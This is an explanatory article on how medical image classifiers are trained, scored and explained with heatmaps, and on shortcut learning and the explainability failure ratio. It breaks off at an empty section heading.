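# Evaluating Explanation Quality Alongside Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Image Classifiers

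## How medical image classifiers are trained, scored and explained

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest radiograph or an MRI scan and returns a score for each condition on a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its diagnostic accuracy, meaning how well its scores agree with the recorded diagnoses. Many classifiers also come with an explanation, most often a heatmap (or saliency map). A heatmap scores each region of the image by its estimated contribution to the classifier's output, and software lays it over the original in colour.

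A classifier can make a correct diagnosis based on the wrong part of an image. Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2018), in *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions*, give the example of a classifier that correctly detects a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) while its heatmap shows that a chest tube or a fold of skin triggered the output. Researchers have therefore tried to score explanations as well as diagnoses, but they disagree about how to do it and how much it matters. Most of their work uses chest radiographs, because hospitals take many of them and several have released large public collections.

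### Learning from labels that carry no location

A classifier learns from labeled images. These usually have study-level labels, which indicate whether a finding is present or absent in the examination as a whole, but not where it is. A finding is a visible sign of disease that a radiologist would report, such as a mass or consolidation (lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air).

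Radiologists normally write their reports in prose, so developers extract such labels from the text. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) did this in *ChestX-ray8* for 108,948 radiographs of 32,717 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their software searched each report for mentions of eight findings, then applied hand-written grammatical rules to discard mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. The rules had to handle phrases like "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where "clear of" rules out all three conditions. On a separate set of hand-labelled reports, 90% of the extracted labels were correct, and the software found 91% of the labels it should have found, but only 40% of those for masses.

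That test compared labels with reports, which is easier than comparing them with images. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from the NIH collection and one other. In that review, the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points below the figures in the datasets' documentation.

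Language models have since made extracting labels from reports much more accurate. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction* (2025) reports 98.1 to 99.0% accuracy on reports of arm and shoulder radiographs. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from a public dataset. The new labels matched the old ones 96.4% of the time, and in a sample of 97 disagreements, radiologists sided with the model in 72. But even perfectly extracted labels lack whatever the radiologist missed or left out of the report, and *Med-AR* (2026), which uses labels of this kind, treats them as weak supervision rather than validated truth about the image. Better extraction also cannot provide an outline of the finding, since reports do not contain one.

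Training itself is a matter of reducing a penalty. For each image and finding the network outputs a number *a* between 0 and 1, and the label *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The standard penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

L(y, a) = −[y log a + (1 − y) log(1 − a)]

If the finding is present and the network outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Over many passes through the data, the training software adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to lower the average loss. The loss formula has no term for which part of the image the output is based on, so using any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss. This includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not evidence of the disease.

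Teaching or testing location requires a reference annotation, which is the outline or box that experts draw and evaluators treat as the true location of a finding. An outline follows the finding's edge, while a box is quicker to draw but includes healthy tissue at the corners. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Annotation Level on Multisequence MRI Models*, timed a radiologist marking liver tumours on the MRI scans of 50 patients. An outline took 3.24 minutes on average and a box 1.52. If radiographs took as long, drawing a single box on each of the roughly 24,600 ChestX-ray8 images with a finding would take a specialist more than 600 hours. Wang and colleagues supplied boxes for 983 images. For each one, a radiologist received the image and the name of the finding and marked where it was.

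### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

A classifier's output is a score, and a doctor usually needs a yes or a no. The decision threshold is the score above which the program flags the finding. Once someone has fixed it, every study falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented example with 1,000 radiographs, of which 100 show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung):

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
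|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 true positives | 180 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 20 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased studies that the classifier flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of healthy studies that it does not flag, here 720/900 = 0.80. Even with both at 0.80, only 80 of the 260 flags (31%) are correct, because healthy studies outnumber diseased ones nine to one. Real classifiers can also produce many false positives. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH radiographs and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false positives, depending on the classifier and the site.

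Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a single pair of these figures depends on the chosen threshold as well as the classifier. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased study scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two diseased studies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased study scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

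AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay high while a deployed system fails. One of Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers, with its threshold tuned on NIH data, detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Its AUROC for oedema at Stanford was still 0.83 because it ranked the patients reasonably well, even though nearly all those with oedema scored below the threshold.

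Researchers can also use AUROC to measure what a classifier gains from more expensive annotations. In *Did You Get What You Paid For?*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) started with 121,356 training radiographs on which radiologists had outlined ten kinds of abnormality. They reduced the outlines to boxes, then to study-level labels, then to study-level labels with random errors imitating those made when labels are extracted from reports, and trained a classifier on each version.

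| Training annotation | What it records | AUROC, 12,000 images | AUROC, 121,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study-level label with simulated extraction errors | Presence, sometimes wrongly | 0.732 | 0.929 |
| Study-level label from a radiologist | Presence | 0.904 | 0.937 |
| Box | Presence and rough location | 0.885 | 0.958 |
| Outline | Presence, location and shape | 0.898 | 0.959 |

The drawings did not improve accuracy with 12,000 images, and improved it by about two points with ten times as many. Given enough of them, error-ridden labels worked nearly as well as clean ones, although real extraction errors are less random than the simulated kind and may do more harm. A developer who cares only about AUROC therefore has little reason to pay for locations, which helps explain why so many classifiers have never had any.

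### How a class activation map works

A classifier trained without locations can still yield a heatmap because the common type of network, a convolutional network, retains information about position. It passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which applies small learned filters at every position. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers that show how strongly one learned visual pattern is present at each position. Chapagai and colleagues ran DenseNet-121, a widely used network, on images of 320 by 320 pixels, which produces 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells.

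Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to turn these into a class activation map (CAM). The method needs a network that ends in a particular way:

1. The network averages each feature map over all its cells, which leaves one number per map.
2. It multiplies each average by a class weight, w_kc, which sets how much pattern *k* counts for or against finding *c*. It adds up the results, plus a constant b_c, to get the score z_c.
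3. To draw the map, the software goes back to the grids before averaging and applies the same weights cell by cell. With A_k(u,v) for the value of feature map *k* at column *u* and row *v*, the map is

M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u,v)

4. The software then upsamples the grid, stretching it to the size of the original image and filling in smoothly between the cells.

For example, if there are only two patterns, and a cell has value 2 for the first (weight 0.5) and value 1 for the second (weight −0.3), the cell gets 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Averaging these results over all cells gives exactly z_c − b_c, because the order of weighting and averaging doesn't matter. The map therefore distributes all of the score except b_c over the image. It contains no information from outside the classifier, and Chapagai and colleagues call it a rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises.

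The method fails for networks that do not end in an average followed by one layer of weights. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, replaces the class weights with gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score changes when one value in a feature map changes slightly. Averaged over the H × W cells of the grid, the gradients give each feature map a weight, and the heatmap is the positive part of the weighted sum:

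α_kc = (1/HW) Σ_(u,v) ∂z_c/∂A_k(u,v)

L_c(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k α_kc A_k(u,v))

If a network ends in the averaging step and single linear layer that class activation mapping requires, the gradient equals w_kc/HW in every cell. Grad-CAM then produces the class activation map with its negative values set to zero, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect the picture. Grad-CAM also works on other networks without rebuilding or retraining them. Chapagai and colleagues were able to apply it to a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches and has no such averaging step.

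The finished heatmap looks smooth, but upsampling adds no spatial detail to the coarse grid underneath. On a 10 by 10 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 320-pixel image. On a radiograph 40 centimetres across, that is a square with 4-centimetre sides, while a lung nodule may measure a few millimetres. A cell's value also depends on pixels well outside its square, because each layer pools information from a wider neighbourhood than the one before. Yao and colleagues attribute the coarseness to this design, in which shrinking the grid lets each feature take in more of the image while limiting computation. Grid size seems to affect how well the network locates objects. On everyday photographs, Zhou and colleagues' modified version of one network, with a 14 by 14 grid, failed to locate the object in 43.0% of images, compared with 49.3% for the original, which had a 7 by 7 grid but was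 the better classifier.

### Other ways to make a heatmap

One common alternative, used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), is to compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel and display its absolute value as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The resulting map is fine-grained but noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and it does not show whether a pixel counts for or against the finding.

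Occlusion is a more direct way to find which regions affect the classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. Where the probability fell sharply, the covered region had mattered. The classifier must run once for every position of the square, which Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, name as the method's main limitation.

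*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient sets its brightness in the heatmap.

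*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Each image region's share is the average change in the model's output when that region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. If the output is 0.1 with regions A and B both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible, then A receives 0.5 and B receives 0.3, which add up to the total rise of 0.8. The number of combinations doubles with each extra region, so in practice software estimates the shares from samples.

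### Scoring the heatmap

Evaluators can measure localisation, which is how closely the area highlighted by a heatmap matches the area an expert marked in the reference annotation, and they usually do so with one of two scores.

The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the reference annotation, or hits/(hits + misses). The rest of the map does not affect the score.

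Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A heatmap has no definite boundary, so the evaluator must first choose a cut-off and keep only the part of the map above it. The same heatmap can get a different IoU depending on how the cut-off is chosen. Zhou and colleagues set it at 20% of the map's maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15%, and Chapagai and colleagues used a rule that picks a cut-off for each map separately.

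The two scores can differ widely for the same map. Suppose a radiologist draws a box of 90 by 90 pixels (8,100 pixels) around a consolidation on a 320-pixel radiograph. The heatmap peaks in the middle of that box, so it counts as a hit. But the heatmap is broad, and the box around the part above the cut-off measures 220 by 220 pixels (48,400 pixels). Even if this larger box contains the radiologist's box entirely, the shared area is 8,100 pixels and the combined area is 48,400, so the IoU is 0.17. If it contained only half of the radiologist's box, the IoU would be 4,050/52,450, or 0.08.

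These proportions are realistic. On NIH radiographs, Qiu found that the median box from a class activation map was 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's. A box that large cannot score above 1/5.92, again 0.17, however well centred it is. The opposite disagreement can also occur, when a map covers most of the finding but peaks just outside its edge and so counts as a miss.

Both scores measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what an expert would expect to see. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Comparing an explanation with a radiologist's box cannot test faithfulness; that requires changing the image or the network. Qiu points out that a map can highlight the right anatomy and still have nothing to do with the prediction.

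## What study-level labels leave unmeasured, and the errors that follow

Cross-entropy loss, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on the study-level labels and the classifier's outputs. Two classifiers that give the same output for every image in a test set therefore get identical scores, even if one responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and the other to a tube beside it. They may disagree on images from elsewhere, where the lung edge and the tube do not occur together, but scores on the original test set cannot reveal this.

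Training cannot separate them either, because many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in networks that detect prostate tumours in infrared images of tissue. Retraining the networks on images with all spatial detail removed, which left a single averaged spectrum per image, lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same change lowered the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary stained slides by more than 20 points. The infrared networks had therefore gained almost nothing from the shape and texture of the tissue. Their accuracy of 76.4% did not reveal this problem, which came to light because networks trained on stained images of the same tissue reached 83.9%.

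### Two classifiers with the same scores

A pneumothorax shows on a radiograph as a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, with air beyond it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is usually much easier to see than the line. Suppose a test set of 1,000 radiographs includes 100 with a pneumothorax, 80 of which also show a drain. Among the other 900, 45 show a drain inserted for another reason, such as removing fluid. Classifier A responds to the line at the lung's edge. It misses a fifth of pneumothorax cases, at the same rate with and without a drain, and mistakes 45 skin folds for this line. Classifier B responds only to drains.

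| | Classifier A (air line) | Classifier B (drain) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, pneumothorax with drain | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Flagged, pneumothorax without drain | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Flagged, no pneumothorax | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If both classifiers output 0.9 for the studies they flag and 0.1 for the rest, each has an average loss of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.875, counting ties as half. These scores depend only on how many studies fall into each cell, so the classifiers can get the same scores while disagreeing on individual patients.

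In an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated, classifier A would still find 80 of every 100 cases and classifier B would find none. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) warned of this outcome after noting that many of the NIH films labelled as pneumothorax show chest tubes.

### Chest drains in real test sets

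Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a real classifier, a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH radiographs, resembled classifier B. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and 80% did. The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The lower figure matters more to patients because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, and patients with a drain are already being treated.

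A performance gap between subgroups does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, since one subgroup may be harder to classify. The same study examined a hip-fracture classifier that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which could be because subtle fractures are harder to see. Pneumothoraces without drains might likewise be harder to detect because they are smaller. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax classifiers gave higher scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, which a difference in size would not explain.

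Newer models show the same pattern. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. They used the SIIM-ACR collection of chest radiographs, in which radiologists have outlined each pneumothorax. About 74% of the radiographs with a pneumothorax showed a chest tube, compared with 11% of those without. Tubes were slightly more common with the smallest pneumothoraces than with the largest, so size cannot explain the advantage a tube gives.

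Li and colleagues first kept each network fixed and trained only a single layer on top of it. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, the two best models they cite found 96.7% and 95.6% of the cases with a tube, but no model did better than guessing on those without one. Retraining the whole network helped somewhat, and one model then found 72.0% of the small cases without tubes. They also trained the networks to outline the pneumothorax, and the tube gave no advantage in this task. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The best network reached only 0.25 on small pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.31 on those without.

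Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models trained to match radiographs with text. Five detected pneumothorax better when the positive cases had drains. The sixth had little performance to lose without drains, since its AUROC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, worse than chance.

One later result looks milder. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a single layer on top of one of those five models and measured an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, their drain group included films with a drain but no pneumothorax. When every film in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help rank one film above another, so classifier B would score only 0.5. A small gap in this test is therefore compatible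 with heavy reliance on drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. For films without pneumothorax, they came from an automatic detector, which had missed drains in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye.

### Hospitals and collections as shortcuts

A shortcut can be something that no one would notice in the image. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of films labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A classifier trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined. It reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, 0.733 on NIH films alone and 0.815 on Indiana films.

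The combined score is higher than either of its parts because AUROC compares pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. Given the prevalences and the sizes of the two test sets, the film with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in roughly 73% of pairs. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues scored such a program and found an AUROC of 0.861.

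A network can easily pick up the information it needs to do this. The team trained a second network to name the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right helped but were not necessary. On average, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film.

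A model that can recognise which hospital an image came from doesn't necessarily rely on that information for a diagnosis. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites research showing that a model can encode an attribute without using it, and measures encoding and use separately. Zech and colleagues tested reliance by changing how well the hospital predicted the label. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group, and trained a classifier on each.

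| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, scores rose at the two training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four unbalanced groups moved in the same direction. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the hospital than the near-perfect recognition of hospitals. For current models, much of the evidence shows that the source of an image can be recognized. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, using only the features that such models extract from a radiograph, correctly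 identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options 85.7% of the time and the institution from 37 options 46.6% of the time. The features therefore still contain information about the source that a diagnostic classifier could use, but this does not establish that one does.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained detectors on positive films from one source and negative films from another. This created an even stronger shortcut, because every difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this type from 408 COVID-19 films, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH films. It performed well on new films from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on films from the Valencia region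 of Spain. The gap remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

Heatmaps then often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources, as well as the image edges and the shoulders, which suggested that the detectors were using these features. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative film, the output for the negative film rose by 13.85 in log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive films, also raised the output sharply. These edits involved only a few images, but they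 test what the output depends on, which a heatmap alone cannot do.

How common such shortcuts are depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in a collection. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely shared COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation seems to help, at least against the shortcuts these networks can detect. Adding more data may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models.

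### Why further accuracy tests can miss a shortcut

Developers can look for shortcuts without using explanations, by testing a classifier at a new hospital or scoring subgroups separately. Both methods work in some cases, but a test at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had entered from the front or the back, at both new and familiar hospitals. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the test. Drains are an example, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with them. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. A classifier that associates portable films with pneumonia could perform well in many hospitals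 and still tell doctors little they didn't already know.

Subgroup scores have a different limitation, because someone must first record the attribute that defines the subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that evaluators therefore miss image characteristics that clinical records do not mention. Even drains are often unrecorded. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest radiographs, has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network to add them and tested it on only 60 images.

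Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a method that needs no such labels. They clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared the clusters' error rates. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the cases had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person still had to look at the clusters and recognise the drain as the difference. The method also did not separate the known subgroups well on a collection of bone and joint radiographs.

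### Six kinds of error

A classifier's diagnosis and heatmap can each be wrong, alone or together. The table shows how these cases would be judged using study-level labels and using a localisation score.

| What happened | Diagnosis, by study-level label | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis from a shortcut | Success | Usually a miss |
| Right diagnosis from the wrong lesion or side | Success | Miss |
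| Right diagnosis, map on a legitimate secondary sign | Success | Miss |
| Right diagnosis from the finding, but the map is badly drawn | Success | Often a miss |
| Wrong diagnosis with a plausible map | Failure | No annotation to compare, if the finding is absent |
| Finding missed, with evidence in the right place but below the threshold | Failure, though AUROC may give credit | Hit, if the evaluator scores missed cases |

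Classifier B correctly detects a treated pneumothorax, but it does so by using the chest drain as a shortcut. A localisation score will often reveal this, but it can miss the shortcut because the drain runs into the space where the air collects. A broad heatmap centred on the drain may therefore peak inside the radiologist's box.

One disease can also act as a shortcut for another, since many patients have several. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal radiographs, then ran existing classifiers on the results. In every classifier, the added disease changed the scores for other diseases. Ark+, one of the foundation models that Li and colleagues tested, was the least affected, but even it gave higher scores for every other finding when the film contained a lung mass. If a patient has a mass in the right lung and a small effusion on the left, such a classifier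 might flag the effusion because of the mass, and its answer would still match the label "effusion". A classifier can also respond to the wrong side when the patient has only one disease. If the left lung has collapsed, a skin fold over the right lung might trigger the output, and the label does not record the side.

A heatmap can miss the labelled finding and still show a legitimate reason for the diagnosis. In *Clinical Explainability Failure (CEF) & Explainability Failure Ratio (EFR)*, Venugopal and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that detects infarcts (areas of dead tissue) on brain MRI scans. Its heatmap highlights a blocked blood vessel instead of the infarct that radiologists have outlined. This would count as a miss under a localisation score, but a doctor would accept the blocked vessel as a good reason for the diagnosis. Similarly, on a chest radiograph, radiologists may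 decide whether a dense area in the lung is consolidation or collapsed tissue by checking whether the windpipe has shifted or the lung has lost volume. The explainability failure ratio that Venugopal and colleagues propose therefore counts a case only after an expert has looked for a legitimate reason and found none. A blocked vessel is part of the disease process, unlike a chest drain, which appears only after someone has made the diagnosis.

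A heatmap can also show the wrong location or size for a finding that the classifier detected correctly. For example, a class activation map with 10 by 10 cells divides a radiograph 40 centimetres across into 4-centimetre cells. If the classifier responds to a 6-millimetre nodule, the cell containing the nodule has the highest value, but upsampling puts the peak at the centre of that cell. The peak can be as much as 2.8 centimetres from the nodule, far enough for the map to be scored as a miss. The way a network combines its cells into one score also affects the map. Yao and colleagues note that networks that take the highest cell tend to underestimate the size of objects, while those that take the average tend to overestimate it.

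In all these cases the diagnosis is right, so the classifier is scored as correct against study-level labels. The heatmap alone may not show which case produced a bright patch away from the finding. An evaluator would learn more by removing the drain from the image, or covering the nodule, and running the classifier again.

A wrong diagnosis can come with a convincing explanation. A classifier might report consolidation in a patient whose lung tissue has collapsed, with a heatmap that sits exactly on the dense area. Written explanations carry the same risk. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models that answer questions about images in words. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" for all 432 NIH films labelled as pneumothorax and gave fluent reasons, such as well-expanded lungs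 with no air outside them. Study-level labels do expose this failure if evaluators report each finding separately, but an average over findings can hide it. MedGemma had the highest average accuracy over seven findings, 69.8%, but found only 38% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu averaged 62.0% and found 67%.

A classifier can also miss a finding when it responds to the right place. Suppose its heatmap peaks on a nodule, but its output is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.5. For sensitivity, this is the same as finding nothing. The case may still contribute to a high AUROC, as the oedema cases at Stanford did, if 0.35 is higher than the scores of most healthy patients. Neither metric measures whether the evidence was in the right place.

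Kale and Bajwa looked for unused evidence of this sort in the two models that always answered "no". They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict pneumothorax from each model's internal values just before it answered. On SIIM-ACR films, the probe's AUROC was 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, and Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding internally but suppress it in the answer. They prefer this result to the one on NIH films, where the probe relied partly on drains, because a radiologist has outlined every pneumothorax in SIIM-ACR. But Li and colleagues found that tubes are nearly seven times as common in SIIM-ACR films with a pneumothorax as in those without, so the probe may still be detecting the tube even though the outlines confirm the pneumothorax.

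## The view that a correct diagnosis should count only when its explanation fits

Developers who audit a classifier usually study its mistakes. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*, a guide for journal reviewers, recommends a failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases. Venugopal and colleagues, a radiology research group in New Delhi, had already recommended examining false positives and false negatives, and in their 2020 paper they added true positives, which they considered the most ignored part of a validation study. Anyone who scores a classifier against study-level labels assumes that when its answer matches the radiologist's, its reasons match too. The group wanted to test that assumption.

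A network may reach a correct diagnosis without relying on the relevant parts of an image. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares three networks that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their predicted probabilities agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99), but their LIME heatmaps shared less than 0.26 of their signal. Part of that disagreement may be noise, because LIME works from random samples. *Edge-Deployable Lightweight Deep Learning for Hypertensive Retinopathy Grading from En-Face OCT* describes an eye scan that a network classified correctly for hypertensive retinopathy (damage to the retina from high blood pressure). The heatmap was faint over a conspicuous cyst-like structure and bright over areas that an ophthalmologist judged to have little diagnostic value.

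### Location first, then reasoning

Venugopal and colleagues define an explainability failure as a true positive that fails two tests in order:

1. **Location.** The evaluator compares the heatmap or box with the radiologist's annotation. If they match, the case passes and the audit of that case ends.
2. **Reasoning.** If they do not match, an expert looks for a legitimate reason why the highlighted region would support the diagnosis. If the expert finds none, the case is an explainability failure.

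The heatmap in their infarct example, which marks the blocked blood vessel and not the dead tissue, fails the first test and passes the second. The explainability failure ratio is then

EFR = explainability failures / true positives

The expert reviews only the cases that fail the first test, so they can overturn a fail but not a pass. If a heatmap touches the finding by chance, it passes and no one reviews it.

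The group calls these failures "clinical" because it judges explanations by what doctors currently know. Some networks predict breast cancer or dementia years before a radiologist can see any sign of it. An expert could not justify such a network's heatmap, even though the network might be right. An explainability failure therefore means that nobody can confirm the basis for a diagnosis, which is a weaker finding than showing that the basis is wrong. This limitation matters less for consolidation, which radiologists can see.

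### Two programs and 157 consolidations

The experiment used 611 frontal chest radiographs: 157 with consolidation, 265 with other abnormalities and 189 normal. A radiologist with ten years' experience in chest imaging labelled them, and the films with consolidation also had boxes marking where it was.

One of the two programs won a 2018 pneumonia-detection competition and draws boxes around dense areas in the lungs. The other, M.CheXNeXt, is an open-source copy of a Stanford classifier. It is a DenseNet-121 that scores 14 conditions and produces heatmaps with guided Grad-CAM, a variant that adds pixel-level detail. The group set each program's threshold to maximize its Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score computed from the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

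| | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidations flagged | 90 of 157 (57%) | 120 of 157 (76%) |
| Explainability failures | 2 | 16 |
| EFR | 2.2% (0.6 to 7.7) | 13.3% (8.4 to 20.6) |
| Consolidations flagged without a failure | 88 of 157, 56% (48 to 64) | 104 of 157, 66% (59 to 73) |

Venugopal and colleagues do not report the last row or the bracketed ranges (95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method), but both can be calculated from their counts. They concluded from the EFRs that the detector was the more explainable program, though it was less sensitive.

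The last row reverses that ranking. It equals sensitivity × (1 − EFR), so it counts both missed consolidations and unjustified detections as failures, whereas EFR excludes the 67 cases that the detector missed. The reversal is less certain than the difference in EFR. If the two programs had read separate sets of films, the 95% interval for the 10-percentage-point gap would run from −0.5 to 21. They read the same films, so a film-by-film comparison would probably narrow the interval, but that requires knowing how often both succeeded on the same film.

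The choice of ranking depends on how bad an explainability failure is. Suppose a justified detection earns 1 point, a miss earns 0 and an explainability failure earns *v*. The detector then scores 88 + 2*v* and the classifier 104 + 16*v*, so the detector wins only if *v* is below −1.14. This means a correct diagnosis with an unjustifiable heatmap would have to do more harm than a justified one does good. That is implausible for the patient being diagnosed, who does have consolidation. It is more plausible if the failure suggests that the classifier will make errors on future patients, as it would if the classifier had learned to recognise chest drains.

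The thresholds also complicate the comparison, because the classifier flagged 30 more consolidations than the detector, and the extra ones may have been harder. If the group had raised the classifier's threshold until it flagged only 90, its EFR could have been anywhere from 0%, if all 16 failures were among the 30 dropped, to 17.8%, if none were.

### What counted as a match

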